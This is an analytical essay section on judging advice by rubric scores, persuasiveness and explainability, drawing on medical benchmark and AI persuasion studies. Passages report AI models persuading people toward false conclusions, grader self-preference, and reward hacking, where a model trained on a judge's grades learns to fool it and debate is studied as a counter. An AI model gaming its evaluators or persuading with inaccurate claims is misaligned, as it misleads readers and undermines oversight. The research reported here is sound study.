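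The points also matter because some criteria are much easier to meet than others. In *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026), three models met 80–90% of the criteria that clinicians had rated trivial but only 32–42% of the critical ones. They did about as badly on criteria of middling importance as on the critical ones, and the study had only five tasks and ten trivial criteria. Although the study concludes that models do worst on the most important criteria, it is better evidence that models miss many important criteria than that importance makes a criterion harder to meet.

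A criterion written for one patient may not suit another with the same symptoms. For *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan. One conversation, originally in Brazilian Portuguese, was about acute chest pain, and replies could earn 9 points for advising an emergency call. The directly translated criterion still required Brazilian emergency numbers, and none of 54 replies from 18 models earned the points. Of the same replies, 48 earned them after the team changed the criterion to Japan's number, 119. One reply's score rose from 0.51 to 0.84 when this verdict and three others changed.

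Most of this did not show in the averages. On conversations that were the same in both versions, 17.7% of verdicts changed when the wording of the criterion changed, compared with 7.3% when the grader judged an unchanged criterion again. Yet across all 79 conversations the models' average score rose by only 0.027, and their ranking stayed largely the same. A hospital might safely have used the translation to choose between models, but would often have been misled when deciding whether one particular letter was good enough to send.

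More than a third of the problems that Hisada and colleagues fixed were in the original criteria and unrelated to Japan. Some criteria had the wrong sign, such as one that deducted 8 points for desirable first-aid instructions. In another case, stopping a medication earned 7 points under one criterion and lost 10 under another, because several physicians had contributed criteria and nobody had reconciled them. To reduce the work, the team had a language model draft the Japanese criteria. Specialists accepted 81% of its drafts and rewrote only 4% of the criteria from scratch, but physicians adjusted the points and removed duplicates themselves.

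### Current scores

In 2025, OpenAI reported HealthBench scores ranging from 32.0% for GPT-4o to 67.2% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning. By November 2026, HealthBench had become less useful for comparing models. *InclusionMed* (2026), which compares medical benchmarks, left it out because the scores of eight quite different models had a standard deviation of no more than 4 points. It used HealthBench Professional instead, a 2026 successor with 525 cases in which clinicians ask for help with their work. The table shows scores on a scale from 0 to 100 for the ten models that did best across all of *InclusionMed*'s tests.

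| Type of task | Median | Best score | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient communication | 69.1 | 82.0 | GPT-6 Astra |
| Medical understanding | 60.5 | 64.6 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Evidence-based medicine | 58.7 | 63.1 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Clinical decision-making | 55.5 | 63.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
| Safety and ethics | 48.8 | 62.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
| Medical calculation | 47.0 | 56.3 | GPT-6 Astra |

A score of 63.6 means that the model earned 63.6% of the available points, after penalties and an adjustment for length. This is not the percentage of its decisions that were right, because a reply with the wrong decision can still earn points if it includes enough sound advice, and one with the right decision can lose points for omitting a follow-up test.

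### Model graders and physicians

A model grader is useful only if it applies the criteria roughly as physicians would. Simple agreement is a misleading measure here because most replies meet most criteria. In OpenAI's own test of its grader, physicians marked a criterion as met 77% of the time, so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time without reading anything. OpenAI used a measure called macro F1 instead. For "met", F1 is

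2 × (times both say "met") / (times the grader says "met" + times the physician says "met")

F1 for "not met" is calculated the same way, and macro F1 is the average of the two. The grader that always answers "met" gets 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", so its macro F1 is about 0.44.

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) report in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* that the benchmark's original grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. Its macro F1 was 0.709, while macro F1 between physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme of the conversation. In the same data, at least two physicians judged each of 29,511 pairs of a reply and a criterion, and they disagreed on 22.5% of them.

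Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the source of these splits. Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, and differences between criteria explained another 15.8%. The rest depended on the particular combination of physician, reply and criterion. Physicians split on 28.0% of judgments when the user had left out relevant facts or written ambiguously, compared with 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. When the medicine itself was uncertain but the question was clear, they split on only 13.4%. Describing cases better should therefore reduce disagreement somewhat, but missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

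Newer graders do better when compared with verdicts that physicians have discussed. Hisada and colleagues had pairs of physicians judge replies separately, then settle their disagreements in a group review. All nine model graders tested agreed with the settled verdicts better (macro F1 of 0.795 to 0.851) than the physicians had agreed with each other (0.756). This doesn't show that the graders are better than physicians, because a mistake by either physician could lower their agreement, whereas the graders were compared with corrected verdicts. The two physicians gave the same verdict 75.6% of the time. If they were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, each would have been right about 86% of the time, roughly level with the best grader.

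*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a fairer comparison. Three senior physicians judge the same replies, and the researchers compare each physician's verdict with the one the other two share, or with a fourth physician's if those two disagree. This shows whether the model grader falls within the range of individual physicians. A grader that passes may still share the physicians' mistakes, just as an expert panel that settles diagnoses may share the mistakes of the doctors it checks.

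### Errors that no criterion covers

Suppose the reply about chest pain also recommends a drug at a hundred times the safe dose. None of the four criteria mentions the drug, so the score doesn't change. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this happens by planting errors in a model's replies to questions from HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and a third benchmark. The thirteen kinds of error included wrong doses, invented studies, missed drug interactions and advice to wait when a patient needed urgent care. A second model inserted one error at a time without seeing the criteria, changing nothing else in the reply. Twelve reviewers, most of them doctors or medical students, checked a sample of 117 pairs of original and altered replies. In 80% of their judgments, they said the error would change the diagnosis or the patient's care.

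The scores often stayed the same. Criteria that named a specific fact were good at catching errors about that fact, but errors that their writers hadn't anticipated tended to go undetected. In a separate experiment with pairs of correct and false answers, Farrow and colleagues removed the fact-checking criteria from detailed rubrics, and the share of ties on the hardest pairs rose from 3.6% to 39%.

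These experiments show how well rubrics detect an error once it is there, but not how often models make such errors on their own. They also don't imply that physicians should write ever longer lists of criteria, since no list could cover every way a reply can be wrong. Farrow and colleagues caught some of the missed errors by adding criteria for known types of error, and others by checking replies against retrieved medical sources. Both methods also flagged some of the original replies. An evaluator could use the rubric to check that a reply includes what it should, and have a physician or a separate fact-checking system look for anything that doesn't belong.

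The gap matters more when developers train models to score well on rubrics. Farrow and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which this training made answers more complete but less factually accurate. Each extra statement may meet another criterion, and a false one loses no points unless a physician thought to penalize it.

### Biases of language-model graders

Some graders are far more lenient than others. *MeditronFO* (2026) regraded OpenAI's model gpt-oss-120b and compared the results with the scores OpenAI had published using GPT-4.1. One grader scored the model 27.4 points higher on HealthBench's hardest questions, and another scored it 6.4 points lower on a set of criteria that several physicians had approved. Rankings seem to depend less on the grader. In *MedPsy* (2026), three graders gave clearly different scores but put the main models in the same order. Scores are therefore comparable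 only when they come from the same grader, and a pass mark such as 60% means little unless the grader is named.

Models also favor their own writing. *DistressBench* (2026) tested 22 models on conversations with people in crisis. When a model compared its own reply with one of similar length that met a criterion its own had missed, it chose its own 92.8% of the time. But when models were shown the criterion, they could usually identify which reply met it. This is a good reason to use written criteria, since a model asked only to pick the better reply will tend to follow its own preferences.

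Criteria may not remove all of the bias, because the grader still has to decide whether a vaguely worded reply meets them. *InclusionMed* used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to grade HealthBench Professional. An OpenAI model came first in all six types of task, and GPT-6.1 Sol beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in each. On the Japanese benchmark, graded by a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, Claude Opus 5.5 was ahead, by 0.613 to 0.574. The benchmarks also differed in their questions, language and treatment of length, so the grader may not have caused the reversal. Regrading the same replies with models from several companies would be an inexpensive way to find out.

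Length can also sway a grader, and a longer reply has more chances to meet each criterion. HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores for length. The adjustment is reasonable for comparing models, but a patient with a complicated illness may need a long answer.

### Confirmed diagnoses and patients' health

Researchers can test whether rubric scores track accuracy by using cases with a known diagnosis. *InclusionMed* includes 312 difficult cases from Massachusetts General Hospital that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published with their final diagnoses. A model reads each case without the diagnosis and gets credit only if its main diagnosis is correct and it adds no unsupported ones. *InclusionMed* averages this result with the HealthBench Professional score to rate a model's reasoning, so the combined figure can't show whether the two are correlated. The project's website has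 the separate results for 22 models, which would allow that comparison, but a high correlation might only mean that some models are better overall. A more informative test would be to write criteria for the 312 cases without looking at the diagnoses, and then see whether replies with higher scores are right more often.

Grading only the final diagnosis can also miss mistakes made earlier in a case. Jiang and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Rao and colleagues in which 21 models worked through 29 cases in stages. The models did best at the final diagnosis and worst at listing the possibilities early on, when they tended to settle on one too soon. With a real patient, settling too soon could mean that nobody orders the test that would have revealed the right answer. Criteria for the early stages can catch this mistake even when the final diagnosis is correct.

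Another approach is to use the patient's outcome when writing the criteria. *CLR-voyance* (2026) uses such "outcome-aware" rubrics to train models that advise on hospital patients. When clinicians reviewed a sample, they kept only 27 of the 71 criteria that penalized unsafe advice, judging the others irrelevant to the case. Criteria based on the outcome can also be unfair. If a patient had a rare reaction to a drug, a rubric might penalize advice that was sensible given what was known at the time.

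A letter could meet every criterion and still not improve a patient's health because the patient misunderstands it, can't afford the tests or never goes back for the next one. To test whether advice from a higher-scoring model leads to better health, a hospital could randomly assign patients to receive advice from a model with a high rubric score or from one with a lower score, with a physician checking both for safety. Serious harm is rare, so the trial might need thousands of patients to detect a difference in it. A smaller trial could at least measure how many patients understood the advice and turned up for their next test.

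## Persuasiveness as a target

Correct advice doesn't help a patient who ignores it. This is the main reason for judging a text by its persuasiveness, meaning how much it changes its readers' beliefs or decisions. But readers can also act on bad advice, so the value of this measure depends largely on whether true conclusions are easier to argue for than false ones.

### Measuring a change of mind

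An evaluator can measure persuasiveness by randomly assigning readers to the text or an unrelated one, then comparing what the two groups believe or do. Suppose 100 residents read the adviser's brief on the traffic charge and 100 others read a brief about parks. If average support for the charge is then 58 on a 100-point scale in the first group and 50 in the second, the traffic brief's persuasive effect is 8 points.

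Without the second group, the evaluator may credit a text for opinions its readers already held. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a quiz with two options per question while a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for the right or the wrong answer. They chose the answer Claude argued for 89% of the time when it was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. Suppose 70% would have answered correctly on their own. Claude would then have raised the share choosing its answer by 19 points when that answer was right and by 16 points when it was wrong, a much smaller difference than that between 89% and 46%.

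Asking readers how convincing they found a text doesn't measure how much it changed their beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a version of GPT-4o that had almost no safeguards. On a 100-point scale, the model raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet people rated its arguments for the theory as clearly stronger than its arguments against, at 4.11 compared with 3.84 out of 5.

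A text can also be clear and useful without being persuasive. A council that already supports the traffic charge may understand the brief and use its figures to set the price without supporting the charge any more than before.

### The case for rewarding persuasion

The argument for making persuasiveness a target has three steps:

1. Advice has value only if somebody acts on it.
2. An accurate warning that nobody believes has therefore failed.
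3. Evaluators should therefore reward texts that move their readers.

Intelligence officers have long argued about how much they should care about influence. Brown (2020) asks in *What If Sherman Kent Was Wrong?* whether Kent's emphasis on academic objectivity has made American intelligence less influential. The 1990 estimate on Yugoslavia is an obvious example for those who want more influence, since policymakers ignored it even though it correctly forecast the country's breakup. Treverton and Miles (2015) examine why they ignored it in *Unheeded Warning of War*.

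Even in this case, the first step is too strong. According to the State Department's *The Breakup of Yugoslavia, 1990–1992*, the estimate also concluded that the United States and its allies could do little to keep the country together. An official who believed every word might reasonably have done nothing. The estimate would then score well if evaluators measured beliefs, but zero if they measured decisions. Advice can also be valuable when it confirms an existing plan, as when a urologist's letter reassures a man who has already chosen monitoring.

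The second step is mostly right, because a warning fails if nobody believes it. But the readers may be at fault. Better writing might not have persuaded the senior officials who considered themselves experts on Yugoslavia. The same estimate might have persuaded officials with no settled views, so its score would depend partly on who was in office.

The third step doesn't follow from the other two. Suppose an analyst studies a neighboring country's troop movements and argues carefully that an attack is coming, but the troops are only on exercise. The more persuasive the report, the more likely the government is to mobilize unnecessarily.

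Whether more persuasive warnings help depends on how often they are right. Suppose an office issues 100 warnings, of which 20 are correct, and ministers act on half of the correct ones and half of the false ones. The analysts then take a writing course, and ministers start acting on 80% of both. They now act on 6 more correct warnings and 24 more false ones. The course was worthwhile only if the benefit of acting on a correct warning is more than four times the harm of acting on a false one. That may well be true of invasions, but it is unlikely for most policy advice. The result would be better if ministers could tell which warnings were correct.

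### Readers who can check and readers who cannot

A council accountant can check the adviser's revenue forecast by multiplying the number of drivers by the proposed charge. If the brief persuades the accountant, that is some evidence that its figures are sound. A minister reading a report about a secret source usually can't check it, and may be persuaded only because it sounds authoritative.

According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), the protection a reader gets from checking depends on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the reader carries out the check incorrectly. Suppose a check passes 20% of false claims, and the reader gets it wrong 10% of the time and then accepts the claim regardless. A false claim survives with probability 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20, or 28%. Three such checks would let through about 2% of false claims if their failures were independent.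 A skillful writer can weaken this protection by drawing attention to the claims that will pass.

Readers who never learn the truth also struggle to tell which advisers to trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 tricky questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model. The model always argued for the right answer with some people and always for the wrong answer with others. When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, people learned to follow the good adviser (67% of the time) more than the bad one (21%). When the researchers didn't reveal it, the bad adviser persuaded people 48% of the time and the good one 38%, but the difference was not reliable.

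The questions were hard enough that people in a trial run did no better than guessing, so participants had little knowledge to check the advice against. They also had only five conversations to judge the adviser. But many readers of intelligence assessments are in a similar position, because they learn the truth late or not at all.

### Persuasion and accuracy in political conversations

The largest body of evidence on persuasion and accuracy comes from chatbots. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to change the views of 76,977 people in Britain on 707 political issues. They measured how far opinions moved relative to a control group. They also checked 466,769 of the chatbots' factual claims using a language model whose ratings they had tested against those of professional fact-checkers. This model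 rated 81% of the claims accurate.

The changes that made the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could be. But when one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. A later version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than an earlier one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

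When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive, so false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. More likely, people respond to the number of claims, and a model that makes more of them also makes more mistakes. An office that promoted its most persuasive writers could therefore end up with less accurate briefs even if nobody intended to mislead. The effect might be smaller in briefs than in conversations, since a single 200-word message moved opinions by only about 7 points.

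Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which compared language models with ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, elite competitive debaters and professional canvassers. Across 18,978 text conversations, AI was more persuasive than every group. It moved political opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, had prepared in advance and could win cash prizes. When people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity, they gave 21 pence more after talking to AI than after an unrelated conversation, compared with 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser.

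AI's advantage over the debaters seems to have come from the amount of information it provided. It wrote 294 words per reply to the debaters' 54, and when the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of checkable claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. That difference is weak evidence because there were only 13 groups. It matters more that people could barely tell when a partner was making false claims. The share of inaccurate claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with the feeling that the partner had lied or made things up. The preference for longer rationales among readers of forecasts may have a similar cause.

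Both Hackenburg studies checked the facts that persuaders cited but not their conclusions, because there is no answer key for whether Britain should adopt a policy. The participants also had little reason to check anything, unlike a council about to spend public money.

Honest writers can give true conclusions an advantage even if readers can't detect falsehoods. Costello and colleagues tested this by telling a standard version of GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Its effect fell from 11.9 points to 4.6 when it argued for conspiracy theories, but only from 12.9 to 11.0 when it argued against them, and the second drop could be chance. Readers were no better at spotting falsehoods, but the model had fewer arguments it could use for false conclusions. This suggests that an office may do more good by checking a brief's claims before anyone reads it than by relying on readers to resist the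 false ones.

### Two sides before a less informed judge

One reply is that persuasiveness becomes a fair target when readers hear both sides, because an opponent has an incentive to point out false claims. AI safety researchers have tested this idea, known as debate, as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

In an early success, Khan, Hughes and colleagues had two copies of a language model argue for different answers to a question about a short story (*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, 2024). The debaters could read the story but the judge could not. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

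Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive by having them write several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most likely to convince the judge. This made AI judges more accurate when there were two debaters, but less accurate when there was a single adviser. Debaters who argued for the correct answer had an advantage, which grew as both sides became more skillful. These results are the best evidence for treating persuasiveness as a fair target, but they depended on a tool that checked whether each quotation appeared in the story. Khan and colleagues point out that without it, the debater with the wrong answer could have invented a different plot.

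Later experiments used questions about the real world. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people with mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about the disease. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about scientific and technological developments that few of them knew much about. The table shows the share of correct judgments before and after the arguments. For the short stories, the "before" figure comes from separate judges who saw no arguments.

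| Study | Judges and subject | One adviser | Two sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | People, short stories | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models, short stories | 48% → 54% | 48% → 76% |
| Rahman and colleagues | People, COVID-19 | 61% → 60% | 63% → 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | People, unfamiliar developments | 51% → 49% | 41% → 58% |

When a single adviser on COVID-19 was wrong and the judge had started out right, the judge ended up wrong about half the time. The improvement in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because the people who heard two sides started below the 50% they would have got by guessing. Their final accuracy was 9 points higher than that of people who heard one adviser, but with only about 90 people in one group and 80 in the other, chance could easily produce that gap. Accuracy rose more when Carro and colleagues grouped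 the judges and took a majority vote, from 43% before the debate to 63% after it.

Debate has helped AI judges less consistently. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, which could be due to chance. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for conditions that explain such differences. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a second model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The critic improved the judge's macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points in three of five combinations of models and made no difference in the other two.

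A critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections. This rests on only five combinations, and stronger models may simply do better on both counts. Still, the conditions make sense for people too. A council gains little from hearing an opponent who knows no more about traffic than it does, or from counting objections without checking them. Elasky and colleagues also found that further rounds of argument added almost nothing after the first critique. An office could therefore ask one well-informed colleague to criticize each brief before the council reads it.

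Opponents may matter even more when writers learn from their scores. A model rewarded for pleasing a judge may learn to fool the judge, which researchers call reward hacking. In the experiments in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the judge's accuracy collapsed when a model trained on the judge's grades without an opponent, but held up when models trained by debating each other. Nobody yet knows whether debate training also works for questions without checkable answers.

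These results give an office good reason to let readers hear both sides, but less reason to score advisers by how often they win. Khan and colleagues had each model argue for both answers so that they could measure debating skill fairly. But an adviser's judgment lies largely in choosing which answer to defend. If advisers choose their own sides, those with better judgment should win more often, as long as the opponents are equally skilled and readers can check the evidence. Otherwise an adviser might win only because nobody competent argued the other side. And when the council disagrees about whether a charge is fair to shift workers, winning the vote doesn't show that a side is right.

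### Movement toward the truth

A second reply is to reward writers only for moving readers in the right direction. If a reader's forecast is p₀ before reading the brief and p₁ afterward, the improvement in the reader's Brier score is

(p₀ − o)² − (p₁ − o)²

where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a warning raises a minister's estimate of an attack from 30% to 60%. If the attack comes, the writer earns 0.49 − 0.16, or 0.33. If it doesn't, the writer loses 0.27. The minister's change of mind is the same in both cases, and only the outcome determines whether it counts for or against the writer.

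Averaging over many warnings doesn't remove the problem. If p is the real chance of an attack, the expected improvement is (p₀ − p)² − (p₁ − p)², so moving from p₀ = 30% to p₁ = 60% helps on average only when p is above 45%. To apply this test, an office would need to know p, which is what the warning is meant to help it estimate.

Rahman and colleagues used a score of this kind, which counts confidence in a correct answer as positive and confidence in a wrong one as negative. Hearing both sides moved judges about 15 points toward the truth, whatever their views on COVID-19. Hearing a single adviser moved skeptical judges 7 points toward the truth, a change that could be due to chance, and moved mainstream judges 13 points away from it. The researchers could calculate these figures because experts had already checked each claim against scientific papers. Nobody can yet score the Existential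 Risk Persuasion Tournament's forecasts about catastrophes by 2100 in this way.

When the outcome is unknown, an evaluator could use an expert panel's view instead, but this would reward writers for moving readers toward the panel's view, including its mistakes. When the outcome is known, the evaluator can score the writer's forecast directly. Measuring the reader's improvement is still worthwhile, because it shows whether the writer conveyed an accurate forecast to the person who needed it.

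### Whether readers understood, remembered and used the brief

A policy office can measure several things about its readers without rewarding writers for persuading them. The most basic is whether they understood the brief. The office could take the brief away and ask them what it recommends, how likely the author thinks the main outcome is, which evidence matters most and what would change the conclusion. The author can say what the brief meant, so the office can check these answers even when it can't check the forecast. If Kent's office had asked a few readers what odds they took "a serious possibility" to mean, it could have discovered the confusion before it sent out the estimate.

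Some readers could guess the answers from general knowledge, so the office should also put the same questions to people who haven't read the brief. Asking readers how much they learned isn't enough, because in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people felt they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims as often as from accurate ones.

Readers also need to remember the brief until they make the decision. If the council votes three months after receiving it, the office could repeat a few of the questions the week before the vote. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later and found that AI's effect on political attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Memory for facts may fade at a different rate, but a test taken right after reading could overstate how much readers will remember when they vote.

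The office could measure use by recording whether officials discussed the brief when making the decision, whether it led them to consider another option or ask for more evidence, and what reasons they gave for following or rejecting it. A rejection with reasons should count as use, or writers would again have an incentive to push readers toward agreement. If a council turns down the traffic charge because the brief showed how much it would cost shift workers, the council has used the brief even though the adviser failed to persuade it.

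The office would also have learned more about the Yugoslav estimate from these measures than from a persuasion score. If officials could state the forecast correctly but never raised it in a meeting, the office would have known that clearer prose wouldn't help, and might have asked the analysts to add what the United States could still do to limit the violence. After the false alarm about troop movements, the office could ask whether the minister knew that the troops might only be on exercise. A minister who knew this and mobilized anyway took a deliberate risk, while one who didn't know may have been misled by a very persuasive report.

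## Explainability as a target

Explainability is how far a judgment comes with an account that others can follow, check and contest. A minister who wants to know whether a persuasive report is also sound has to look at the reasons behind it. Some people value explainability because they hope explanations will help readers spot wrong judgments. Others think anyone who loses out from a decision deserves reasons for it, even when it is correct.

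### Understandable, faithful and sufficient

An explanation is understandable if readers can follow it, faithful if it reflects what produced the judgment, and sufficient if someone else could use it to check the judgment. It can have any one of these properties without the others.

| Explanation | Understandable | Faithful | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A urologist writes "you remind me of patients who did well", which is the real reason | Yes | Yes | No |
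| An analyst who learned of a new airfield from a spy cites only satellite photographs that clearly show it | Yes | No | Yes |
| A company prints out every number inside its AI model | No | Yes | No |
| An adviser who copied a traffic forecast from another city says that it "reflects local conditions" | Yes | No | No |

The analyst's explanation may be good enough if the photographs settle the matter, because readers then don't need to know about the spy. But if the photographs only partly support the conclusion, readers can't tell why the analyst is so confident, and they won't know to lower their own confidence if the spy turns out to be a liar.

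The answers also depend on the reader. A patient may follow a letter that quotes his test results but be unable to check its recommendation, while a second urologist could check it from the same letter.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology sets similar standards for AI systems, which McMahon (2024) summarizes in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*. Under these standards, a system should supply evidence or reasons that users can understand and that correctly reflect how it produced its output. The system should also operate only in the conditions it was designed for, and only when its confidence in the output is high enough.

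### Why reasons matter apart from accuracy

Suppose the council adopts the traffic charge, and a cleaner who can't change her shift asks for an exemption. If the council replies only that she doesn't qualify, she has nothing to dispute, but if it says she could take the bus, she can point out that the first bus arrives after her shift begins. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer group BEUC, makes the same argument about decisions on credit, insurance and jobs.

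The cleaner needs a faithful explanation, meaning one that gives the council's actual reason for refusing her an exemption. If the council really refused because it had already granted as many exemptions as it wanted to, she could win the argument about the bus and still not get an exemption.

Reasons also help assign responsibility. If a brief shows that its traffic forecast came from a consultant and that the adviser chose the price, a later inquiry can find out who made a mistake. McMahon, a US government intelligence analyst, thinks human analysts must remain responsible for their assessments when they use AI. They can hardly defend an assessment to a minister if they don't know what it is based on.

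Finally, reasons make it easier to find errors and to revise a judgment when a premise turns out to be false. McMahon imagines a surveillance team following a suspected spy, who drives through stop lights, goes the wrong way down a one-way street and pulls over. An AI tool could report only that the suspect drove "evasively". If it instead lists what the team saw and cites a source on how spies avoid surveillance, an analyst can check whether the label fits. If a later report shows that somebody else was driving, the analyst knows to drop the conclusion about the suspect. Directive 203's standard on sources serves the same purpose.

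Among these benefits, finding errors and revising judgments are ways of becoming more accurate, so an office that could be just as accurate without giving reasons wouldn't need reasons for those purposes. But applicants need to be able to contest decisions even when the council is highly accurate on average. If it wrongly refuses only one applicant in a thousand, that applicant still needs a way to show that the refusal was wrong.

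### Legal duties to give reasons

The law requires many public bodies to explain their decisions. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires this of the EU's administration. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act generally requires federal agencies to state briefly why they have denied a request. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Supreme Court held that judges must assess an agency's decision on the grounds the agency relied on when making it, so its lawyers can't later defend it with better ones. This is a legal version of faithfulness, though a court may never learn of a motive that officials kept out of the record.

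Article 86 of the EU's AI Act extends the idea to some decisions that organizations make with AI. The text, on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, even if they can't show that it was wrong.

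The right covers only uses that the Act lists as high-risk, except safety components in critical infrastructure. *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion on the article, covers the list, which includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services such as health care, and systems that prioritize emergency patients. A man could therefore ask for an explanation if an authority used such a system to refuse him publicly funded surgery, but apparently not if his urologist used AI to help read a scan. The cleaner's exemption probably wouldn't count as an essential service, and if an official refused it without using AI, Article 86 wouldn't apply.

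An organization also can't avoid the duty just by having an employee sign off on the system's recommendation. Wendehorst and Dorffner argue that the right covers, in principle, any use of a system that could substantially influence the outcome. This goes somewhat further than the special rules for automated decisions in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. They add that a 2023 ruling by the EU's highest court narrowed the gap by treating an automatically produced credit score as a decision in itself when a lender's choice depends heavily on it.

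It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. Most of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Article 86 is outside the chapter that lawmakers postponed, but the right it grants depends on that chapter's rules for classifying systems as high-risk. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, those rules will apply to the listed uses only from 2 December 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in writing technical standards and setting up national oversight. An organization that receives a request before December 2027 could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk yet, and a court may have to decide whether that argument is valid.

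### The case for accuracy over explanation

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should not require explanations from AI systems that are demonstrably accurate. Doctors often lack the kind of theory that lets structural engineers explain why a bridge will stand. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilize mood for half a century without being sure why it helps. If a hospital accepts an effective drug whose mechanism is unknown, London sees no reason for it to reject an accurate diagnostic system on the same ground.

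London also argues that plausible explanations can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed they were wrong. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although researchers usually have a theory of why each should work. Doctors' own judgments are also often opaque. An experienced doctor may adjust a treatment for a patient's age and other illnesses without being able to say exactly how, and another doctor might adjust it differently.

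London therefore wants hospitals to test each system on the specific task it will perform, compare it with the alternatives in trials that measure patients' health, use it only for that task, and keep checking it afterward. London gives the example of a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as safer than average because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where they did well. Its developers preferred a less accurate model they could read and correct. London replies that the network was right about who would die under normal care, and that using it to decide who needs intensive care would be the mistake. This is a fair reply, but somebody still has to notice what a model is predicting, and that is easier with a model people can read.

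In 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues criticized the explanations themselves. Software often explains its reading of an X-ray with a heat map that colors the areas that most influenced the model. If the map highlights part of a lung, the doctor still doesn't know whether the model responded to signs of pneumonia there or to something irrelevant, and may assume it was the pneumonia. Ghassemi and colleagues recommended thorough testing instead of reliance on such explanations, at least until better methods of explanation exist.

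London called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", since patients may die if doctors choose a less accurate one. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, reply that a blanket preference for more accurate models can also be a prejudice. Patients benefit from a system only through how they and their doctors use its output, so a slightly less accurate system that they understand might lead to better care. Clinicians may also refuse to use a system they can't interpret, however accurate it is.

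Suppose an unexplained system diagnoses 900 of 1,000 patients correctly, and an explained one only 850. For this reply to hold, the explanations must help doctors correct over 50 more mistakes than they introduce by overruling right answers. If doctors catch 40% of the explained system's 150 mistakes but overrule 2% of its 850 right answers, they gain 60 correct diagnoses and lose 17. The total is then 893, which is still worse than following the unexplained system blindly. Doctors would probably catch some of the unexplained system's mistakes too. The dispute therefore depends heavily on how well explanations help people notice errors, which researchers can measure.

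### Whether explanations help readers catch errors

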